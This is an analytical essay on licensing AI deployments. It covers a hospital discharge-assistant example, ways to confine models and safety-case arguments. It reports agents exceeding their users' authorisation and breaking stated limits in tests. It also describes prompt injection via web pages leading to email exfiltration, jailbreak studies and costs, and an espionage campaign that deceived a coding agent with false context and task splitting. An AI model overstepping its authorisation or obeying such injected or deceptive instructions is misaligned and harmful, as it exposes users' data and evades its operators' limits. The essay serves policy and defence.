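Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, provide a framework with most of the fields an application would need. They wrote it to help prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, not as a licence form. Because researchers disagree about which abilities would let a system escape control, and at what level, Stix and colleagues focus on the system's surroundings, which an operator can list and change today.

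The applicant starts with the deployment context, which combines a use case with an environment. An army might use one AI system to transliterate old documents and another to help aim its weapons. The two systems share an environment, but only the second deployment is high-stakes. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and features such as complexity or short reaction times would help the failure spread. Stix and colleagues give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as examples. The applicant then works out how a failure could spread through connected systems, including ones that do not use AI, and considers whether the deployment should go ahead at all. Stix and colleagues would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

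The declaration next covers the system's tools and permissions, which should be limited to those the task requires. For each one, the applicant lists every action it makes possible, including harmful ones, and narrows the tool or permission as far as feasible.

The applicant narrows the deployment mostly through permissions, giving each system the fewest it needs to do its job. Computer security specialists call this rule least privilege. Each extra permission also makes the system somewhat harder to oversee. For example, a system that may run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. The applicant should also consider whether the system could persuade its users to grant it more affordances or permissions.

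Stix and colleagues try the method on an assistant that manages someone's inbox. As first proposed, the assistant can use the internet, the calendar and the user's files, and it may read, send and delete emails and download attachments. They remove internet access, because the user can supply any missing information, and deletion, because archiving is enough. The assistant might see only a folder that the user fills and a calendar that shows busy and free times without details. It could also need approval before sending anything.

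Their example leaves out attackers, as they acknowledge. A stranger could send an email with instructions that the assistant then obeys, which is known as prompt injection. A licence form would have to cover such attacks. It would also need a separate entry for users, which the framework lacks, and evidence that each limit holds.

### An invented application from a hospital group

Suppose a group of six hospitals wants a general-purpose model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family physician what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The group rents the model from an AI company, which runs it on its own servers. This example and all its figures are invented.

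| Field | The hospital group's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft a discharge summary from one adult patient's record, for a doctor to correct and sign |
| Excluded uses | Children's and psychiatric wards; treatment advice that is not already in the record; letters to insurers or lawyers |
| Users | 400 ward doctors, each with a personal hospital login; no patients |
| Environment | General wards in six hospitals, inside the existing records software |
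| Independence and harm | Gives information only; a wrong dose in a signed letter could kill a patient |
| Affordances | A connection to the records database and one to the AI company's server |
| Permissions | Read the current admission of the patient whose record the doctor has open; write one draft. The system may not sign, send, delete or change anything else |
| Human involvement | A doctor must open the draft and sign it before it enters the record |
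| Connected systems | The pharmacy's software reads signed summaries automatically |
| Likely attacks | Instructions hidden in a referral letter that someone has scanned into the record |
| Bounds and evidence | It cannot open a second patient's record: the database grants access to one at a time, and testers failed to get round this. It cannot contact any other server: network settings and test results. Medicines match the chart in 99% of drafts: a check of 2,000 past admissions |

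The bounds in the last row differ in strength. The database will block any attempt by the model to open a second record, provided the model cannot bypass the database. The 99% figure was measured on past patients and could be lower on a ward with unusual ones. Even at 99%, the group would expect 20 faulty drafts in every 2,000, so a great deal depends on doctors reading the drafts before they sign, which some won't do on a busy afternoon.

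Stix and colleagues mention that the EU's cybersecurity directive lists health among its most critical sectors, so the environment may be high-stakes. The use case is lower-stakes, because a doctor has time to catch a mistake. The entry for connected systems is important because once the pharmacy's software has read a signed summary, a wrong dose could reach the patient's medicine bag without anyone else checking it.

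American law might not require any of this from the hospitals. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper notes that documentation tools may not be medical devices, though Covington points out that the paper does not explain where the line falls. The FDA also updated its guidance on which decision-support software falls outside the definition of a device, as Carey reported in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. If the assistant began to recommend new doses, it would move along the FDA's first axis, from giving information towards directing an action, so the exclusion of treatment advice is an important part of this application.

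### Adding web search or email

Suppose the doctors ask for web search, so that drafts can reflect the latest guidelines on blood thinners. The purpose and the users stay the same, but the bound on contacting other servers no longer holds. Web search lets the assistant read pages, but every search also sends words out of the hospital, and a query that contains a rare diagnosis, an age and a small town could identify the patient. The assistant would also be reading pages written by strangers, any of which could contain hidden instructions.

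Web search fails the test of necessity because the hospitals can keep copies of the guidelines on their own network and let the assistant search those. A regulator should therefore refuse the assistant access to the open web but allow it to search the local copies.

Email is harder to refuse, because getting the summary to the family physician on the same day is clearly useful. Without further limits, though, the assistant would be acting rather than only informing people, and it could send an uncorrected draft or the wrong patient's letter, which nobody could take back. The group could restrict the recipient to the physician named in the patient's registration, allow only the signed summary as an attachment, and require the doctor to press "send". With those limits, the assistant would hardly need email, since the hospital's existing software could send the letter once the doctor has signed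 it.

Giving a hospital assistant both web search and email is riskier than giving it either tool alone. With both, a stranger could plant instructions on a web page that get the assistant to email them a patient's notes. With search alone, the attacker would have to extract the notes through search queries or page requests. With email alone, the attacker would first have to plant instructions in the hospital's records or in a message that the assistant reads. The checklist in Stix and colleagues examines affordances one by one, so applicants will identify a dangerous combination only if they also properly carry out the paper's broader analysis of plausible failures. An applicant who adds a connection should have to justify every bound in the form again.

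### "General assistant" and "coding agent"

One way to test a declaration is to try to name a lawful request that would breach it. A request to write to an insurer or to work on a child's record would breach the discharge assistant's declaration, but no lawful request would breach a declaration for a "general assistant". "Coding agent" also permits a wide range of uses, because writing a program that sends emails, moves money or trains another model is still coding.

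A vague purpose also makes testing harder. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when a system has one task, evaluators know what to measure, can limit the inputs to those the task involves, and can repeat each other's results. With a general-purpose model, they rely on tests of broad abilities such as reasoning, which often have only a weak connection to performance in real work. Further training on one task doesn't solve this, because the model can still do many others. Unlike a licence for a "general assistant", a declared deployment gives evaluators a specific output to check, such as a discharge summary they can compare with the patient's chart.

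A declaration for a coding agent can still be useful if it tightly limits the agent's tools and permissions. For example, a company could declare an agent that repairs failing tests in one named collection of code, on a machine with no internet connection and no stored passwords, where an engineer must approve each change. The agent has broad skills, but these limits restrict what it can affect. By contrast, a harmless-sounding purpose, such as correcting spelling on a company's website, limits an agent very little if it has administrator access to the server.

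Refusing broad declarations is a drawback for the many customers who want a general assistant so that they don't have to decide in advance what it will do. Stix and colleagues admit that their limits make systems less useful, and they expect the pressure for wider permissions to grow as models improve. A regulator could reasonably exempt a general assistant from licensing if it only answers questions, but require a narrow declaration once it can access patient records or a payment system. That approach would do little about dangerous answers, which an assistant can give without any tools.

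### Narrow licences that add up

Even precise declarations can fail to limit what several systems do together. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) suggests that a specialised system skilled at a certain kind of scientific research, but not at hacking or persuasion, seems much less dangerous than a general system and about as useful for curing cancer. But he also warns that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems "can end up acting as a quite general and agentic system".

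Carlsmith was writing about systems, but the problem also applies to licences. The invented hospital group might later obtain licences for assistants that order medicines, book transport and allocate beds. Each could have tight permissions and pass on its own. But if the bed assistant's output prompts the discharge assistant, and the discharge summary prompts the medicine order, the four assistants will together run much of the discharge process, a deployment that no application described.

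The four assistants can coordinate more easily if they all run on the same general-purpose model and can pass instructions to each other in plain English. This weakens any protection that might come from difficulty of coordination, which Carlsmith lists among the drawbacks of specialised systems. The assistants would also share the model's faults. McDermid and colleagues describe common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. If the model misreads a new drug abbreviation when writing a summary, the assistant that orders the medicine may misread it too and miss the error.

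The entry for connected systems should address this. The applicant would name every system that sends data to the assistant or reads its output, and would need approval to add a connection. The regulator would review all of an organisation's licences together. This approach works within one hospital group but works poorly between companies, because a hospital cannot know whether an insurer has set its own AI agent to read the letters and act on them.

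### Uses that nobody foresaw

The FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical language model that treats depression. According to Mondaq, one of the risks they raised was "scope creep", in which people use a device for more than its intended purpose and outside the settings where its maker validated it.

The discharge assistant could go beyond its declared purpose without anyone adding a tool. If doctors can type corrections to a draft, one of them will eventually type a question about a patient's potassium level. The application excluded treatment advice, so an answer would breach the licence. The permissions wouldn't prevent it, because the assistant would read the same record and write in the same box as it does when drafting. Innolitics reports that the FDA would assess conversations along realistic paths because a chat that starts by giving information can end up directing what someone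 does.

Other new uses would be welcome. A doctor might ask for the summary in Polish because the patient's family speaks little English. The declaration neither allows nor forbids this. A strict rule would make the doctor wait for the regulator or break the licence to help a patient, but a loose rule would also allow the potassium question. The hospitals could reduce the problem by asking ward staff beforehand what they would be tempted to try, then declaring which uses they will allow and which they will block. The regulator could also approve small amendments quickly when they add no new tools, kinds of user or recipients. If the family is to read the Polish summary, they would be new recipients, so it would not qualify for quick approval. Perhaps it shouldn't, because a relative is less likely than a physician to notice a wrong dose.

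### The exclusion clause of December 2022

An applicant can also rule out a dangerous use in the declaration without doing anything to prevent it. The EU nearly let companies avoid the main duties of its AI Act this way.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal tied the strictest duties to a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose system has no particular one. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, tried to close this gap in its December 2022 version. That version would have applied adapted versions of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. The next article would have exempted a provider from these duties for a system if it had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information.

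The exemption applied only if the provider made the exclusion in good faith, had no sufficient reason to think that the system might be misused, and acted on learning of misuse. A company with millions of customers always has reason to think that some of them might misuse its product, so on a strict reading almost no large provider would have qualified and the clause would have been useless. On a loose reading, one sentence in the terms of service would have been enough, which would have made the exemption far too generous.

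The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not include the exemption and places separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models. It does keep a smaller version of the idea. When a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system in this way.

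What remains is easier to defend because it determines who must carry out a provider's duties after a customer has ignored the instructions. Those duties fall to the customer, so the high-risk use is still regulated. Under the Council's clause, an exclusion would have released the provider from its duties before anyone had shown that the exclusion worked.

The hospital group's line about treatment advice is the same kind of exclusion. It states what doctors may not do and helps a regulator assign blame, but it is not a bound until the group shows what happens when a doctor asks about the potassium anyway.

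## Keeping a general model inside its declared context

An operator who has declared what an assistant may not do must still prevent it from doing those things. Six measures are available, and most of them leave the model's abilities unchanged.

| Measure | How it works | What it can stop | What ability remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator writes the purpose and exclusions into a standing prompt, which the model receives with every request | Requests that the model treats as outside its purpose | All of it |
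| Further training | The operator trains the model on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse | Requests similar to the refused examples | Nearly all of it |
| Filters | Separate software checks requests or answers and blocks some of them | Text that the filter can recognise | All of it, behind the filter |
| Least-privilege access | The surrounding software gives the model only the tools and data its task requires | Actions, whatever the model tries | All of it, with fewer ways to act |
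| Identity checks | Users must log in or prove who they are | Use by strangers | All of it, for anyone who gets in |
| A smaller model | A large model produces examples of the task, and the operator trains a smaller model on them | Tasks the smaller model never learned | Whatever the smaller model knew before, plus the task |

### Instructions

Instructing a model to stay within its declared context is the cheapest way to keep it there. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well such instructions work on 20 models with downloadable weights and six with private weights. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, each specifying a role, allowed and forbidden topics, and a stock reply for anything else. Each assistant then received 50 English questions within its purpose and 3,351 outside it, the latter taken from a collection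 of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | In-scope questions answered | Out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

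The best models of 2025 did well on these undisguised out-of-scope questions. Most models did much worse when Lei and colleagues disguised the questions as in-scope ones, but such disguise is an attack rather than ordinary use. A refusal rate means little without the share of in-scope questions the model answers. Mistral refused almost everything it should have, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

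Small changes to the setup had large effects. Qwen-3 (32B) refused 97% of out-of-scope questions when it answered directly but only 38% when it reasoned at length first. With the same change, the refusal rate of a sister model, Qwen-3 (30B), rose from 82% to 100%. Lei and colleagues also tried following each request with a sentence telling the model to return to its standing prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 98% of out-of-scope questions, up from 70%, and still answered almost as many in-scope ones. But the same sentence cut the share of in-scope questions that Gemma-3 (27B) answered from 74% to 37%. An operator who changes a setting or a sentence in the prompt therefore needs to run the test again.

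An exam question put to a bank assistant is also an easy case, because it is plainly off topic. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are only partly allowed. For example, if a customer with diabetes asks a food company's assistant about lunch, the assistant may describe the products but may not give personal medical advice. They generated 30 fictional companies with a total of 882 rules, and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. The five models they tested made errors in 2% to 4% of cases when they faced the rules one at a time, and in 16% to 49% when the rules applied together. When the assistants made errors on the combined rules, they usually either gave what they should or withheld what they should, but didn't do both.

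Liu and colleagues chose requests that were likely to cause failures, so these figures don't predict an assistant's error rate in ordinary use. In a smaller comparison, the error rate was 32% with their method for finding difficult combinations of rules, and 4% when a model wrote requests directly from the companies' rules. But difficult combinations are common in practice. Of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, 48% involved more than one rule, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong. Liu and colleagues also put 30 of their requests to each of the city governments' public chatbots in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 answers incorrect.

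If a doctor asks about a patient's potassium in a tool that is only allowed to summarise the record, the question is much more like these mixed requests than like an exam question.

### Agents that do more than their users asked

Instructions matter more when the model can act. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so only the instructions restricted the models. Four recent models exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, the user asked for a sales target stored in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

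Most overstepping happened without an attacker. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. More reasoning made no overall difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, though this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

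Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. Every task they tested was based on a case where an agent had already overstepped, and ordinary errands may be less difficult. However, they counted only the forbidden actions they had specified in advance, so they would have missed others.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks in which an agent could reach the goal only by breaking the stated limits. The models stayed within the limits in 34% to 87% of runs. Caldwell and colleagues treat the violation rates as an upper bound for work that an agent can finish without breaking its limits. The model with the best record was also one of the two weakest and completed only 12% of the tasks when there were no limits, so part of its good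 behaviour may have been lack of skill. But greater skill did not always mean more violations, since Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the eight, stayed within the limits in 70% of runs, while the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 34%.

Caldwell and colleagues also wrote each set of limits twice, once as a casual message and once as a formal document with numbered areas and rules of engagement. Overall, the formal version worked no better. An applicant therefore can't make an instruction reliably confine a model by drafting it more carefully.

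Tests of this kind also don't show whether an agent respects unwritten limits. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so an agent has to infer much of it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when the prompt states the limits, the test measures whether the agent can match its actions against a text, which is easier than inferring the limits. A regulator should test a licensed deployment's written limits as written, but an agent that passes may still do something harmful that nobody thought to forbid.

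### Further training and filters

An operator can train a model to refuse requests outside its declared context instead of relying on a prompt. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this on small models that are now old. In one experiment, a model was supposed to perform language tasks, such as summarising, and refuse mathematics and programming requests. With only a two-sentence instruction, it refused 70% of those requests. After further training (fine-tuning) on examples of good answers and refusals, it refused 95%.

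The fine-tuned model refused only 28% of forbidden requests of kinds it had not seen in training, compared with 42% for the instruction alone. When the researchers swapped the allowed and forbidden tasks, fine-tuning did increase refusals of unfamiliar requests, but only from 28% to 52%. They advise fine-tuning on a wide variety of refusals. An applicant can hardly collect examples of everything a general model might be asked to do, so a regulator should withhold some kinds of request from the applicant and test the model on those.

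Yunis and colleagues built a filter, separate from the model's own decision to answer, that uses the model's internal activity to classify each request as relevant or irrelevant. In the first experiment, it caught 91% of the unfamiliar requests but also blocked 19% of the requests the model was supposed to answer. In the second, those figures were 93% and 4%.

Neither measure removes much of the model's ability. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal processing mainly at the end of the prompt, and they suspect that this leaves the model open to attack. Circuit Breakers, a more invasive method that disrupts the internal patterns behind unwanted answers, changed processing across the whole prompt and was more robust, but it was hard to tune. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, make the general point that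 refusal training, output filters and classifiers restrict a model's output but leave the underlying ability intact.

Filters are more dependable when they compare a model's output with something definite. Deciding whether a sentence counts as treatment advice is difficult, but ordinary software can check whether every dose in a draft also appears in the patient's chart. An operator who can rewrite an exclusion as this kind of comparison will have much better evidence that the exclusion holds.

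### Permissions, logins and smaller models

Least-privilege access does not depend on the model following its restrictions. If the surrounding software had blocked the forbidden actions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same behaviour would have led to failed attempts rather than breaches.

A list of permitted tools is too coarse for this purpose, though. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) observes that the meaning of a command depends on its arguments, the state of the environment and its effects. Deleting a file is harmless if it is a temporary copy but disastrous if it is the only one. The software therefore has to restrict which files, recipients or records a tool can access. This is feasible for a database query but much harder for a tool that runs any program the model writes. Permissions also don't stop the model from giving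 bad advice.

Identity checks keep out unauthorised users and record who asked for what, so an organisation can trace a breach to a person. But everyone who gets in can still use the model's full abilities. The checks also don't address the failures described so far, most of which happened with honest users making ordinary requests.

Replacing the model with a smaller one is the only measure in the table that might remove abilities. The usual method is distillation, in which a large model does the task many times and the smaller model learns to imitate its outputs. If the smaller model were trained from scratch only on discharge summaries, it could not learn to write malicious code. But because the task needs fluent language, an operator would normally start with a small general model that has already learned about many other subjects.

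Small size does not substitute for narrow training. Qwen-3 (1.7B), one of the smallest models that Lei and colleagues tested, answered 82% of in-scope questions but refused only 19% of out-of-scope ones. The model had not been distilled for a single task, so the result is not evidence against distillation. It does mean that a regulator should ask what a smaller model was trained on, and what it can still do, before giving any credit for its size.

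### Evidence that a regulator could ask for

Tests should cover the whole system as users will get it. Zhang and colleagues ran each model inside three harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of them and 19% in the third. A developer's test results for the bare model, or for the model in another product, are therefore weak evidence about an applicant's deployment.

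The regulator should ask for complete logs as well as results. In the tests by Caldwell and colleagues, an automatic check of whether the agent had submitted the forbidden answer caught 227 violations. A second AI model then read the full logs of the other runs and flagged 331 more. A human expert confirmed only 36 of a sample of 50, so some of those were false alarms. Even so, the automatic check had missed many agents that broke the rule without gaining anything, or that obtained the answer but didn't submit it.

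Sample size limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose an applicant puts 300 out-of-scope requests to an assistant and it refuses them all. By a standard rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that received 10,000 such requests a year would fail about 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. A limit that the database enforces needs different evidence, namely the database settings and a record of failed attempts to get past them.

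The applicant would bring all this together in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends conditional claims, which state the context, what the controls cover and the assumptions made about the model's abilities, so "The assistant is safe" would not qualify. The applicant could instead claim that the assistant cannot open a second patient's record while the database enforces one session per patient, and an inspector could check the database to confirm that it does.

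### Two kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (2024) divides the arguments for an AI system's safety into four groups, two of which matter most for a deployment licence. An argument from inability supports a capability bound (the system could not do the harm), and an argument from control supports a deployment bound (its surroundings prevent the harm). The paper gives an example about AI systems that might copy themselves across the internet, which has this structure:

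*likely safe if (unable to replicate) or (weights secured and actions on the server well monitored)*

If a model is unable to do harm outside its declared context, no other safeguard is needed. Otherwise, the weights must stay secure and the monitoring must keep working for as long as the system exists. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) states that control arguments depend on the controls always being in use, an assumption that fails if someone steals or publishes the weights and runs the system elsewhere.

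Control arguments can also depend on how fast people react. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. The argument assumes the developer can notice a growing risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold, with one month as a placeholder for how long this takes.

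Stolen weights matter more for some harms than for others. A thief who runs the model at home gets no access to a hospital's records, so the hospital's argument about its database still holds. But a hospital can no longer argue that the assistant cannot help anyone write malicious code because a filter blocks such requests, since the thief can run the model without the filter. A regulator could therefore accept the operator's evidence about harms that depend on the operator's tools and data, but would need evidence from the developer, who holds the weights, about harms that any copy of the model could cause.

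Changes to the system can affect both kinds of harm, whether the operator adds a connection or the AI company updates the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that such updates can happen outside the system owner's control, so an operator who rents a model may be unable to freeze the version the regulator approved.

### Could a language model be a "Bounded AI"?

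Mateusz proposes a standard that draws on both kinds of argument. A Bounded AI, in his sense, can have large and useful effects, but they stay within a chosen domain and obey constraints there. Its specification has to answer four questions:

| | Size of effects | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |
| Outside the domain | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |

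The system qualifies if one can infer from the answers that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz wants stronger bounds outside the domain, because people usually have less control there. Larger or less certain effects also call for more assurance that people can interrupt them. The designers must understand the domain well, so he rules out handing over AI safety research as a whole, but not some of its subtasks.

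Some deployments of a language model could plausibly meet the four-part specification, such as the narrowly declared coding agent that works offline and needs an engineer's approval for each change. Inside its domain, the agent only makes suggestions, which the engineer can reject, and it has no effects outside the domain until the company ships the code. The weak point is that the engineer may overlook a flaw, and customers may be running the program by the time anyone notices the flaw.

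However, Mateusz also gives each of his example systems a list of forbidden capabilities, and a general language model would not meet most of these restrictions. His software agent must be skilled at writing software but unable to introduce security holes deliberately. Anyone who can find and repair a security hole knows enough to create one, so it is hard to see how an agent could have only the ability to repair them. His laboratory assistant must read the scientific literature but be poor at modelling human psychology, whereas general models learn language from text full of people persuading each other.

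Mateusz replies first that abilities are less closely linked than people expect. He noted in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. He accepts that such gaps may close, and a licence should not rely on an unplanned weakness that the next version may lack. His second, better reply is that developers can shape abilities on purpose, since a model for drug research doesn't need to learn about politics. That would satisfy the list, but it requires a training decision that the operator of a deployment cannot make.

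### Removing abilities during training

The simplest way to keep an ability out of a model is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied this method as support for arguments from inability, on the reasoning that if many attempts to restore an ability fail, the model probably lacks it. The paper found data filtering useful "but not unbreakable" for models with published weights.

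One difficulty with filtering is deciding where a subject ends. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, with a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, because articles in those fields also contain biology. A model trained without the medical articles would be a poor basis for any hospital tool. The paper proposes reserving some of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject and directing what the model learns about that subject into them. Unlabelled biology text also mostly changed the reserved parameters, so the developer doesn't have to find every relevant article.

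The other difficulty is cost, because a developer who wants five versions of a model with different abilities has to train five models. Roland and colleagues get all five from one training run. They add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject, so that a layer computes

*output = core(x) + a · virology(x) + b · cybersecurity(x) + …*

where *x* is the layer's input and each of *a*, *b* and so on is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time. Switching the module off later removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

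Each version's score on a subject is the fraction of ordinary training needed to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 matches a normal model, and 0.6 matches one whose training stopped 60% of the way through. In a first experiment with children's stories, topics that stayed switched on scored 0.95 on average, while one switched-off topic, stories about deadlines, scored 0.61. A model trained without any stories in that category still scored 0.65, because it had learned a good deal from the other categories. Removal is therefore a matter of degree when subjects overlap.

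Roland and colleagues then used real texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Their method matched data filtering, and the removed abilities were harder to restore than after "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. They tried to restore the abilities with only about half a million tokens (word fragments) of text, and they expect a more determined effort to recover part of the ability. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The gap between models with and without the removed data widened with size, which is encouraging for larger models.

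With such a model, a regulator could require a hospital to keep the virology and cybersecurity modules off as a condition of its licence. The hospital would then have something close to an argument from inability for those two subjects. But it could meet the condition only if the AI company had chosen the subjects before training and built the model around them, so a rule about one deployment would in practice be a rule about how companies train models. The company would also still hold the complete version.

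Most declared purposes are also too narrow to enforce by removing knowledge from the model, because removal works on whole subjects. An assistant that summarises medical records has to know what a dangerous potassium level is. The same knowledge lets it answer a doctor's medical questions, so the operator still needs instructions, filters and permissions to limit it to summarising.

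## Misuse by people the licence does not bind

Instructions, filters and permissions can keep a system within its declared context when the operator has applied for a licence and means to comply. The misuse objection to deployment licences is that people who want to do serious harm are seldom in that position. A licence places duties on the applicant, and harm can still come from:

- a user of an approved service, who gets it to help with something its operator never intended;
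- an applicant who lies about the purpose;
- someone who never applies, and runs a model privately or uses a service that has no licence.

A measure that works well against one of these people may do nothing about another.

### Users of an approved service

The operator of a licensed service relies on safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring to stop customers from misusing the service. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

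In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers tested the leading models of four companies with 1,500 attacks, each a combination of known techniques mostly adapted from public sources. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The full test set contained 360 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one field.

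| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on two models withstood attack, while those on two others were bypassed for less than $300 each. Grok 4.5 was weakest on cyberattacks, where bypassing its safeguards cost $24.

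The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help someone cause harm. The jailbreak counts are probably too low. In a sample of 600 hand-checked responses, the automatic graders missed 24% of the successful attacks and counted 2% of the failed ones as successes.

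A newer model can be safer in one field without being safer in others. The expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields. A regulator would therefore need separate results for each field.

Government testers have had more success against well-defended models than FAR.AI did. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was getting harder. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the expert time needed for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, between two models released six months apart. Davies, a researcher at AISI, also found that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, so developers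 have to work on safeguards deliberately.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which take more resources but can work better against strong defences. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI reports 91.5% for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. These figures seem to describe the models' own refusals, so separate filters may stop some of the remaining requests.

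A US government order of 12 June 2026 raised the question of how much resistance to jailbreaks a licence should demand. The order told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the reason appeared to be a jailbreak that had led Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known software flaws. Testers from the US government, AISI and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

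Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a licensing authority would face the same difficulty. If every safeguard can be broken with enough effort, the authority could approve nothing under a rule that required an unbreakable one. It would instead have to set a minimum effort that a safeguard must withstand, perhaps in hours of expert work, and set it higher for safeguards against help with a pathogen than for those against help with a phishing email.

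There is also a case for holding every licensed service with a text box to a minimum standard. Someone refused by one service can try another, so a single weak service undoes much of the protection the others provide. FAR.AI proposes a standard requiring models to resist readily available attacks that other developers already defend against. Timm and colleagues stress that meeting it would not show that a model is secure. A pharmacy chain could not fix a model that failed the standard, but it could rent a different one.

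### Applicants who lie about the purpose

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group had used the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

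The operators had told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

The argument that safety depends on context is little help here, because the attackers supplied the context and the model could not check it. A licensing authority could at least ask for a company's registration and the names of its past clients and staff. That would stop an amateur, but an intelligence service could set up a real company or recruit an existing one.

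Security testing is an especially hard purpose to verify because honest testers and attackers both look for flaws and try to get in. Only the tester has the owner's consent, so an application that says just "defensive security testing" is nearly worthless. The authority should ask which systems the applicant will test and get confirmation from their owners. The operators of the espionage campaign could hardly have supplied that confirmation for thirty victims.

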